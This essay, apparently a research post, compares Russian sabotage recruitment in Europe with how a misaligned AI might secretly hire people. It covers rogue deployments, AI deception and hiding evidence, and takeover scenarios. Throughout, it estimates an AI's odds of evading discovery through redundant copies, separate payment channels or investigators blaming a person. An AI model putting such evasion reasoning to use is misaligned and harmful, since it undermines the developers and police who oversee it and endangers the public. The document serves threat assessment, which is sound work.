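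Money was the most important motive in ICCT's data. RUSI cites a former Polish intelligence officer who estimates that money is the main motive in about 95% of recruitment in Poland. ICCT says that payment motivated every perpetrator except one, but also that nearly all the believers acted out of conviction, so most believers presumably had both motives. Believers often received several thousand euros, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to attempt more ambitious attacks.

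These figures support the argument about AI more than the figures on accomplices do. About 85% of the perpetrators were not known to believe in Russia's cause, and an AI could offer them what Russia offered. But the figures come from people who were caught, and a defendant may find it safer to admit to greed than to loyalty to an enemy state. Even if twice as many were believers, most recruits would still have worked for money.

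### What a task costs

According to RUSI, recruiters have offered as little as a few dollars for graffiti and as much as $10,000 for a killing. Installing a camera might earn $400. A Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received roughly $600 for reconnaissance in Poland in 2024. In a case that investigators attribute to the GRU, three saboteurs got around $1,000 each. Recruiters often offer Ukrainians only about a tenth of what they promise recruits in Western Europe.

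If an AI wanted 20 tasks done at €1,000 each, they would cost €20,000. If three-quarters of its recruits took the money and did nothing, it would have to pay for 80 attempts, or €80,000. Andon Labs gave Luna more than that to start its shop. At the lower Ukrainian rate, the 20 tasks would cost only €2,000, but the AI could not use that rate if its target was a building in London.

So the sums would not be much of an obstacle. A capable AI might even earn €20,000 by doing remote work under somebody else's name. The harder problem is getting and keeping access to accounts. Someone else legally controls the accounts that Luna and the agents on RentAHuman use, and can stop their payments.

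RUSI describes Russia paying recruits with cash that couriers carried across borders and with money sent through lawyers and the accounts of acquaintances. If the authorities close one channel, the handler can use another. An AI with only one account could no longer pay any of its recruits if that account were closed, and most of them would soon stop working. It could recruit people to hold money for it, but they could steal from it more easily than from the GRU, which is better able to punish them.

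### Targets, materials and the people in between

Russia sometimes lets recruits suggest the target. Earl's handler picked the warehouse in Leyton, but Privet Bot's operator told the journalists' invented recruit to suggest his own target. An AI could find most buildings from public information. It would have more trouble finding out where a particular person would be on a given day, which an intelligence service can sometimes learn from intercepted calls or stolen records.

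A state can also send someone to check the result in person. ICCT describes a GRU network that twice tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that makes military goods for Ukraine. The network included a Cuban whose job was to assess the damage. Someone who visits the site is harder to fool than a handler who sees only a video. An AI could hire a second person to check on the first, but it would then have to decide whether to believe that person's report.

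The same network had a Colombian intermediary in Spain, and ICCT links its members to other Colombians who carried out sabotage elsewhere in Europe. States may also share such contacts. ICCT and GLOBSEC have suggested that Russia subcontracted some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which has ties to Foxtrot, a criminal network based in Sweden. This is only a hypothesis to explain why Russia has carried out so few attacks in Scandinavia. If it is right, Iran did the work to win favour with Russia. An AI that had to conceal what it was would find it hard to ask for help in return for its favour.

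Whether materials are an obstacle depends on what the AI is trying to do. It would struggle to get devices like those used in the parcel fires. But to rent a building and fill it with computers, as in Holden Karnofsky's scenario, it would need only things any company can order and someone to sign for them.

### Somewhere for the AI to hide

A handler in Moscow can lose every recruit in Britain and still be safe. An AI would have similar safety only if it ran where its developer could not find it or switch it off.

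METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. The report concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

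METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months, so its finding may understate what newer models can do. The companies could also have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The assessment is still more informative than anything the companies have published about themselves, because outsiders did the testing.

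An AI that wants to stay hidden must also avoid leaving evidence. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that current systems are still relatively bad at this. In recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs. In one case Rein cites, monitoring software at OpenAI flagged an agent within 15 minutes, although the company took another two and a half hours to stop it. Rein warns that an agent might learn to tamper with the records.

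A rogue deployment that lasts only hours or days has little time to recruit. El Money took about half a year to bring a recruit from posters to arson. But Earl's crew needed only four days, and AISI took three days to notice what Mythos 5 was doing. A short-lived deployment could therefore have time for one quick job if it found the right recruit immediately. It could hardly build a trusted group of people like the GRU's.

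### When a failed attack is still useful

According to RUSI, an attack that fails can still spread fear, tie up police and show Russia how well a country protects its infrastructure. Even an attack that does little damage can be costly to respond to. After the parcel fires, cargo companies and aviation authorities tightened their security procedures.

The purpose of some operations is publicity. Two Moldovans painted dozens of Stars of David around Paris on the orders of a foreign handler, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread pictures of them online. RUSI also mentions a recruit who, before his attack, had prepared a social media post presenting the damage as a sign of public anger at local support for Ukraine.

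An AI seeking computers, money or control of a facility would usually need its tasks to succeed, and would prefer to keep them secret. Suppose each task has a 30% chance of success. A state that orders 20 unrelated attacks can expect six to succeed, and the other 14 may still serve its aims. An AI whose project needs five particular tasks would have only about a 0.2% chance of completing all five on the first attempt.

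If the AI attempted each task up to five times, its chance of completing all five tasks would rise to about 40%, assuming the attempts were independent. But it would also have roughly ten failures on average, and any of them could alert somebody. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because warehouse staff who have caught one intruder will watch for the next.

This contrast does not hold for every aim. Even a botched fire could be useful to an AI that wanted to distract the authorities or frighten officials out of regulating it. An AI might also need only one thing done once, such as getting a copy of itself out of a building. The state cases are a better precedent for an AI that wants disruption than for one trying to build something.

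Arrests can also help Russia. Many of the people detained in Poland were Ukrainian, and RUSI thinks Russia chose them partly so that Poles would blame Ukrainians for the attacks. If so, each arrest does some of the damage the handler wanted. An AI would rarely benefit from an arrest in this way. It might care as little about its recruits as the GRU does, but it would have to worry more about what they could tell the police.

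### A state with an AI recruiter

If a state used AI to recruit people, the AI would conduct the conversations and the state would supply money, targets, materials and refuge. The AI would not need to be misaligned, since it would be doing what its users wanted.

There is little public evidence of how far states have got with AI. The most detailed example is an AI assistant planned for the FSB, and it was not a recruiting tool. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes documents that hackers took from Micord, a technology company in Kazan. Micord was building a system called PAUK ("spider") for the FSB department that deals with terrorism and threats to the constitutional order. Journalists have linked that department to surveillance of opposition activists.

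PAUK was supposed to collect news from websites and Telegram channels and help officers prepare daily briefings for the FSB's leaders. Officers would also have been able to ask a chatbot about restricted material. Its answers could have included a person's full name, date of birth, phone number, car model and number plate. An FSB official expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later. Micord stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system.

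A tool that quickly finds personal details could help a recruiter choose someone to approach or threaten. Callers in Ukraine used a pharmacy's customer data in a similar way. But the published documents do not mention recruitment, and a handler would also need software that could hold a conversation. The failure suggests that a large intelligence service can find it hard to build even a search assistant. It is weaker evidence about whether officers use ordinary chatbots, which require no contractor. The scam workers in Southeast Asia used such chatbots without building anything.

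Developers of commercial chatbots can close a state's accounts if they discover what it is doing. They have less control over models that people can download and run themselves. Micord planned to use one of these, Meta's Llama 2, which Meta could not have switched off remotely.

AI would probably help Russia more with approaching people than with carrying out more serious attacks. Most of Russia's recruiting messages already take only a few minutes to write, so labour is not the main constraint. Reliable recruits, devices and intermediaries are scarcer, and Iran's extra recruiting in Israel led to no known killings. AI might help more where handlers spend months befriending lonely people, which takes a lot of work.

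A state's use of AI could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to direct human operatives. An AI that worked as a handler for an intelligence service would have a budget, a list of people who had already committed crimes for pay, and officers who expected it to deceive strangers. If it began to pursue its own aims, it would already have most of the things in the table. Its officers might notice an unexplained task, but they would have less reason to suspect a secret message to a saboteur than a shopkeeper would if the shop's AI sent one.

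### METR's review of Anthropic

An AI that recruited people for itself would have to do so without its developer noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated those capabilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples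 that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. They considered catastrophic harm in general, so their conclusion applies to recruitment only indirectly.

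The reason they gave matters here because greater capability would give an AI only some of what it lacks. A more capable AI could hide its activity better, judge recruits better and keep a rogue deployment going for longer. It would still have no old friends in Poland and no country that refused to extradite its recruits. It might find substitutes, such as a well-paid criminal group, but each one would increase the number of people who knew something about the operation.

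### Whether an AI would need secret recruits

The comparison so far assumes that the AI would have to work in secret. An AI that already ran factories, warehouses and data centres could just instruct the people who worked there. If AI systems gain power that way, saboteurs recruited on Telegram are a poor guide to what those systems would do with it.

Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes a world much like this in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He thinks the most likely route to catastrophe begins after companies and governments have deployed AI very widely, with AI systems running infrastructure, writing most code, managing investments and doing much of the work of law enforcement. He considers a single AI outwitting a world of humans possible but less likely. He does not discuss recruitment, but the AI systems in his scenario would have little need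 to recruit people.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect AI to direct people openly. They divide a future surge in industrial production into three stages. Human workers take directions from AI in the first stage, and robots replace them in the second. Luna's staff and the workers on RentAHuman are small examples of the first stage, and none of them had to be tricked into accepting a job from software.

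The objection is a strong argument against treating covert recruitment as the main danger, but it is less persuasive for the period before AI systems have that much authority. An AI seeking something its developer would forbid could not simply ask for it at work, and AISI's test shows that a model may deceive strangers while pursuing a fairly ordinary task.

An AI can also deceive people it directs openly. A warehouse worker who installs servers on an AI manager's instructions may know who gave the order but not what the servers are for. The couriers in the parcel plot were similarly uninformed, but the warehouse worker's job is legal and comes with a contract. Such a worker would be much less likely than one of Iran's recruits to refuse the task or report it. The safeguard would then have to be someone who understood the whole project, and Christiano expects fewer and fewer people to have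 that understanding.

Widespread deployment could also make it easier to catch a single AI system that recruits people. In Christiano's account, other AI systems do most of the monitoring, and they would usually report or oppose one that misbehaved. He worries that many systems could share the same flaw and all turn against humans when they expect to succeed, as soldiers might join a coup once it looked likely to win. If those systems were already doing the monitoring, they would not need to hire people to disable it.

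Christiano also warns that if developers train a model not to repeat each bad act they catch, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the acts that people are likely to catch. A model that learned the second lesson would have little reason to start by paying strangers for graffiti and move on to arson later, as Russia does. If AI systems made no small, clumsy attempts at recruitment, that would therefore be only weak evidence that they would not attempt something larger.

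## What the arrest record predicts

European police have caught many people who did jobs for Russia, but few of the people who gave the orders. The important number for an AI is how many jobs it could order before investigators worked out who was behind them. The published record gives only a rough idea of that number because it consists mostly of solved cases.

### Why 81% is not a success rate

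The best-known count of attacks comes from ICCT's *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, written with GLOBSEC. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that the two organisations found 110 acts of sabotage and attempted attacks between January 2022 and July 2025. The attackers carried out 89, and the authorities foiled 21.

The attackers carried out 81% of the known plots. However, security services often keep foiled plots secret, and the researchers think the real number of foiled plots is significantly higher than 21. If it were three times as high, the share carried out would fall to 59%. The count also leaves out recruits who took some money and did nothing, because only their handlers know about them. But it leaves out fires that nobody has linked to Russia too, which would raise the share, and nobody knows which of these omissions is largest.

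"Carried out" also means only that something happened, so the Leyton fire counts even though the handler complained that it was too early and too small. Recruits can also do too much. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* warns that relying on amateurs risks unintended escalation.

The campaign as a whole has done worse than the 81% figure suggests. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises a paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, which concluded that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine and that European defence spending had risen by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

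### Counts from 4 to 800

ICCT's own total had reached 151 incidents by February 2026. Only 12 of the 41 it added came from the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The other 29 were older, including 20 from 2024, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends.

Other organisations get very different totals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, counted four incidents in the first half of 2025 (cited in Small Wars Journal, 2025). The risk firm Dragonfly has counted more than 800 since the start of the war (reported in Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*).

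| Who counted | What they counted | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | Sabotage and attempted attacks, January 2022 to July 2025 | 110 | Vlasenko |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | The same, February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | ICCT |
| CSIS | Arson and serious sabotage, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 2, 12 and 34 | RUSI |
| CSIS | Sabotage and attempts, first half of 2025 | 4 | Small Wars Journal |
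| IISS | All Russia-linked operations, October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90 (calculated from the published percentages) | The Insider |
| Dragonfly | Anything potentially linked to Russia, since the start of the war | Over 800 | Cole |
| German authorities | Suspected sabotage attempts, 2025 | 320 | ICCT |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from how each defines an incident. For example, stray military drones make up over a third of the incidents Dragonfly counted in 2026. A low count for a recent period may also mean only that investigators have not finished their work. After CSIS counted four incidents for early 2025, ICCT added eight from the same months to its data.

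The IISS figures suggest the attacks are becoming more dangerous. Sabotage rose by 16% in the year to September 2026, even though total Russian operations fell. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents with explosive devices from four to 11. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) notes that these figures come from an expanded dataset, so they can't be compared with the IISS's 2025 study.

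### How often anyone finds the culprit

Germany's 320 suspected attempts in 2025 matter most for the AI comparison because the authorities rarely identified the perpetrators. ICCT's data include only 15 German incidents across all four years, which would be less than 5% of the 320 even if they had all happened in 2025. Germany probably solves a larger share of the real Russian operations than that, since many of the 320 were presumably accidents, thefts or the work of domestic extremists.

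Arrests are much more common once the authorities have linked an incident to Russia. The IISS recorded 29 incidents in Poland between October 2025 and September 2026, and 16 of them (55%) ended in arrests. In Dragonfly's figures, arrests vary widely by country. Between January 2022 and August 2026, the Baltic states made 89 arrests over 100 incidents, while Germany, France and the UK together made 69 over 210. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and made no arrests.

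These are counts of arrests, and one incident can lead to several. Dragonfly also points out that drone, ship and cyber incidents have produced no arrests, so countries with more of these incidents will look worse at catching suspects. But it thinks some authorities do pursue suspects more actively than others.

A recruit's chance of arrest could be a few percent or more than half, depending on the country and on which incidents one counts. The chance that investigators trace the recruit's orders to whoever gave them must be lower, but nobody has published a figure for it.

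### Long sentences in Russia

Russia prosecutes people for similar attacks on its own territory. The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026) reports on a study by the human rights project Pervy Otdel and the research group Parubets Analytics. Russian courts issued eight sabotage verdicts between 2012 and 2021, and 300 since February 2022. The yearly number of verdicts rose from 20 in 2023 to 78 in 2024 and 101 in 2025, and had reached 105 by the end of September 2026.

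The researchers have data on 423 convicted people. Of the 304 whose prison terms they know, 222 got ten years or more. At least 90 further cases were still before the courts, and the researchers know of only one case that ever collapsed.

The study covers everyone convicted of sabotage, so it does not show how many found the work online. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports on 39 people who allegedly did. They were 15 to 30 years old, were active in 17 regions, and received sentences of 10 to 26 years for offences such as burning aircraft, transport infrastructure and communications equipment.

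The FSB is the only source for the more interesting parts of that report. It said Ukrainian services had recruited the 39 through Telegram groups offering quick money, and that the handlers then blocked them or paid much less than promised. The FSB has an obvious reason to blame Ukraine, and another to tell young Russians that such work does not pay.

Convictions are a weak check on these claims. The Insider's *Dissidents by chance* argues that the Kremlin now labels random people as traitors and terrorists. The authorities also classify the identities of most people convicted of sabotage, which makes the cases hard for outsiders to examine. Still, Ukraine's military intelligence acknowledges such operations, and Russia's own recruits often go unpaid too, so the FSB's account is at least plausible.

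If much of the arrest record is accurate, long sentences have not stopped people from accepting the work. Russia raised the maximum term under the main part of its sabotage law from 15 to 20 years in 2023, and convictions rose every year afterwards. Some of that increase may reflect prosecutors using the tougher law more often. But recruits probably don't expect to get caught, and some may not know the penalty. An AI would probably still find willing recruits after courts had jailed earlier ones.

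### Tracing the payments

The case of Laken Pavan, the Canadian teenager who did reconnaissance in Poland, shows what investigators can learn from a payment. According to court documents that Saito, Koper and colleagues reviewed for Reuters, FSB officers recruited him at 17 in Russian-occupied Donetsk. In May 2024 he was running out of money in Copenhagen, so he messaged his handler, whom he knew only as "Slon" (Russian for "elephant"), to ask for bitcoin.

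Bitcoin's public record shows which wallets sent money to which others, but it does not name their owners. Global Ledger's *crypto clues in the teen spy case beyond the reuters story* describes how the firm traced payments back from Pavan's wallet. The firm found two payments on 20 and 21 May, worth about $600 together, that allegedly came from the FSB, and a third, of about $74, that supposedly came from his mother.

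RUSI says the $600 originated in a mining pool, a group of people who combine their computers to earn bitcoin and share the proceeds. Thousands of people may contribute to one pool, so the trail alone could not identify whoever paid Pavan. Polish police arrested Pavan on 23 May because he turned himself in, not because of the tracing. The tracers supported the later Reuters investigation.

In the GRU case, three saboteurs were paid about $1,000 each from one wallet belonging to a broker. Analysts traced the money back to a single source, probably a business in Ukraine that exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. Once police know of such a wallet, they can watch for new payments from it and might find a recruit before the attack. But RUSI says authorities usually identify a handler's wallets only after making arrests, so they have to catch the first recruits some other way.

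An AI that paid all its recruits from one account would have the same weakness as the GRU's broker, because any recruit could lead investigators to all the others.

### Recruits who were never caught

Kevin Riehle, who studies Russian intelligence, thinks the focus on arrests is misleading. In *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, published in The Moscow Times, he objects to the word "disposable" because it directs attention to the agents who failed. Others may have done a small job well and moved on to harder ones without being noticed, so they would not appear in any data.

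Riehle's evidence is mostly historical. After the Second World War, Soviet services recruited Japanese prisoners of war, trained them and sent them home. One of them, Masaji Shii, became a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and a damaging Soviet agent. When Soviet services lost touch with some of their West German recruits, they sent spies to find them and put them back to work. The services would hardly have done this for people they considered disposable.

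But a service that has held and trained a prisoner knows far more about him than a handler knows about someone who answered an advert. Even that knowledge did not always help, since another of the returned prisoners, Mitsuhashi Masao, was working for the Americans all along. The history shows that Soviet services hoped their low-level agents would improve, but not how many did or how often this happens on Telegram.

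Recent cases give Riehle some support. ICCT found that handlers often started people on simple tasks for very small sums, then raised the difficulty and the pay. In Latvia, prosecutors charged four people over an arson attack in autumn 2023 and preparations for another in early 2024. The group had also filmed further targets. Police detained three of them only in spring 2025, about a year and a half after the 2023 attack, when the fourth was already in prison for something else.

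There could be many more such people. ICCT has identified 172 perpetrators in 151 incidents, and about nine in ten acted with somebody else. If the incidents involved just two people on average, they would have had about 300 participants, counting people once for each incident they joined. Either some people took part in several incidents, or many participants remain unidentified. Both are probably true, and both fit Riehle's argument.

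Riehle's example of Dylan Earl is weaker. Earl's handler gave him harder work after the fire, but police arrested him within three weeks. A handler can hope that a recruit will last and still accept losing him, so Riehle's view is closer to the usual one than it sounds.

The arrest record may make remote recruitment look clumsier than it is, because the handlers who chose recruits well and moved slowly left the least evidence. An AI could be at least as patient as those handlers, so the record may also understate how well an AI could recruit.

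### Arrests seldom reach the handler

Only one of ICCT's cases involves officers of the Russian security services, and nine more involve people with ties to them. Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, so police now have fewer chances to catch an officer in the act. Even the people who do the work can get away. Notes from Poland reports that Interpol has issued notices for the two main suspects in the railway attack.

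Investigators do sometimes get above the level of the recruit:

- In December 2025, Notes from Poland reported that prosecutors had charged a Russian accused of running at least 30 operatives for the FSB.
- EUalive's *Cuban dance instructor recruits random people to carry out acts of terror* describes how journalists from four broadcasters identified a recruiter by name in 2026.
- In October 2026, according to The Insider, Turkey detained 85 gang members linked to an arson attack on a Starlink station in Poland. German police arrested a suspected organiser the following month.
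- On 4 December, the Ukrainian site Texty (2026) reported that police had exposed an international network that recruited people for Russian services to commit killings and arson in Ukraine and Europe.

Losing an organiser must hurt Russia more than losing a teenager recruited to commit arson. But most of these organisers seem to have been intermediaries between the recruits and the intelligence service, and the officers who used them can look for others.

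Russia has also carried on after governments blamed it publicly. In August 2026, a drone carrying explosives turned up at Leipzig airport, where a Ukrainian cargo plane was a possible target. Germany accused Russia and moved to close the Russian consulate in Bonn. Poland has closed all three Russian consulates in the country, and Russia closed three Polish ones in return. CP24's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026) reports the IISS's view that arrests, expulsions and closures have not deterred Moscow. There might have been more attacks without them, but that is impossible to check.

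Russia can risk being caught because nobody will abolish the GRU over a warehouse fire. A company that learned its AI had ordered such a fire would probably switch the AI off the same day.

### The odds of staying unnoticed over 20 tasks

Suppose an AI orders *n* tasks, and for each one investigators have a probability *p* of discovering that the AI was behind it. If the tasks are independent, the chance that they never discover the AI's role is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 tasks, this is 36% if *p* is 5%, and 82% if *p* is 1%.

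| Tasks | No discovery, at 20% each | No discovery, at 5% each | No discovery, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 0.6% | 37% |

If each task has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one has been discovered passes 50% at the 14th task. At 1%, it takes 69 tasks. A small project could therefore easily go unnoticed at either rate, but a long campaign would probably be discovered.

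Nobody knows the right value of *p*. The 5% happens to be close to the German ratio, but that ratio concerns a state that everyone already suspects, and police who are not looking for an AI would find one less often. An AI would also leave traces that a Russian handler doesn't, such as logs on its developer's computers, and the developer might notice those even if no recruit is arrested.

Failed attempts can also expose the AI. If it needed 80 attempts to get 20 tasks done, as in the earlier cost estimate, and each attempt carried the same risk as a completed task, its chance of staying unnoticed would fall from 36% to 2% at the higher rate, and from 82% to 45% at the lower one. People who report an approach instead of accepting it would lower that chance further.

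Real tasks would not be independent, and this can help or hurt the AI. Suppose all 20 tasks share one weakness, such as a single payment account, and investigators have a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that they discover nothing is then 95%, compared with 36% if the tasks were independent. But if they do find the weakness, they learn about all 20 tasks at once.

Each new task can also help investigators solve the earlier ones. Counter-terrorism officers took over the Leyton investigation only after a second warehouse had burned in Madrid. In October 2026, Lithuanian police linked arson attacks on Starlink stations in three EU countries to the same group. If the chance of discovery were 1% for the first task and rose by one percentage point with each task, reaching 20% for the twentieth, the AI would have about a 10% chance of staying unnoticed throughout, compared with 82% if the risk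 had stayed at 1%.

Delays in discovery favour the AI, mainly when its task is short. Most of the incidents that ICCT added in its update had happened well before the researchers learned of them. An AI that needed one thing done within a week could have it done long before anyone identified who had asked, though investigators would find an operation meant to occupy a building for years while it was still running.

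### If investigators blame a person

The calculation assumes that investigators who trace an order recognise that it came from an AI. They might not, because a recruit could tell them only about a Telegram account, and most officers would assume that a person was typing. If they blamed a human four times out of five, a 5% chance of tracing an order would mean only a 1% chance of identifying the AI. The AI's chance of remaining undiscovered over 20 tasks would rise from 36% to 82%.

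Governments in Poland or Estonia would probably assume that human was a Russian officer, since they are quick to blame Russia and usually have good reason. A mistake could be dangerous. Estonia decided in November 2026 to close its border crossings with Russia after a suspected GRU plot, and a government might respond similarly to an attack that no Russian had ordered. Moscow would deny involvement, as it always does, and few people would believe it.

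The investigators might instead trace the payments to the AI's user or to an employee of its developer. This would protect the AI less well, because the suspect would know he had not sent the messages and have good reason to hand over his computer to prove it. Police would probably also freeze the accounts, which would stop the payments even if nobody suspected the AI.

### If nobody can switch the AI off

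An AI might also survive discovery. If investigators had a 5% chance of discovering each task, an AI that could survive one discovery, perhaps because a second copy was running somewhere else, would have a 74% chance of getting through 20 tasks, compared with 36% for an AI that could not survive any. One that could survive two would have a 92% chance. These figures assume that the first discovery would not make the next one more likely. This assumption favors the AI, since its developer and the police would by then be searching for copies.

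If copies of the AI were running where nobody could switch them off, it would be in much the same position as a handler in Moscow. It would lose a recruit, and perhaps an account, with each arrest, but another copy could start again with somebody new. The European record suggests that catching recruits would not be enough to end such a campaign. In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents could not yet set up a deployment this robust.

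Even then, the AI would lack the protection Russia gets from being a nuclear power. European governments respond to Russian sabotage by closing consulates rather than attacking the GRU's headquarters, because an attack could start a war. They would have no such reason to spare a data centre they knew was running a rogue AI, unless it was in a country willing to defend it.
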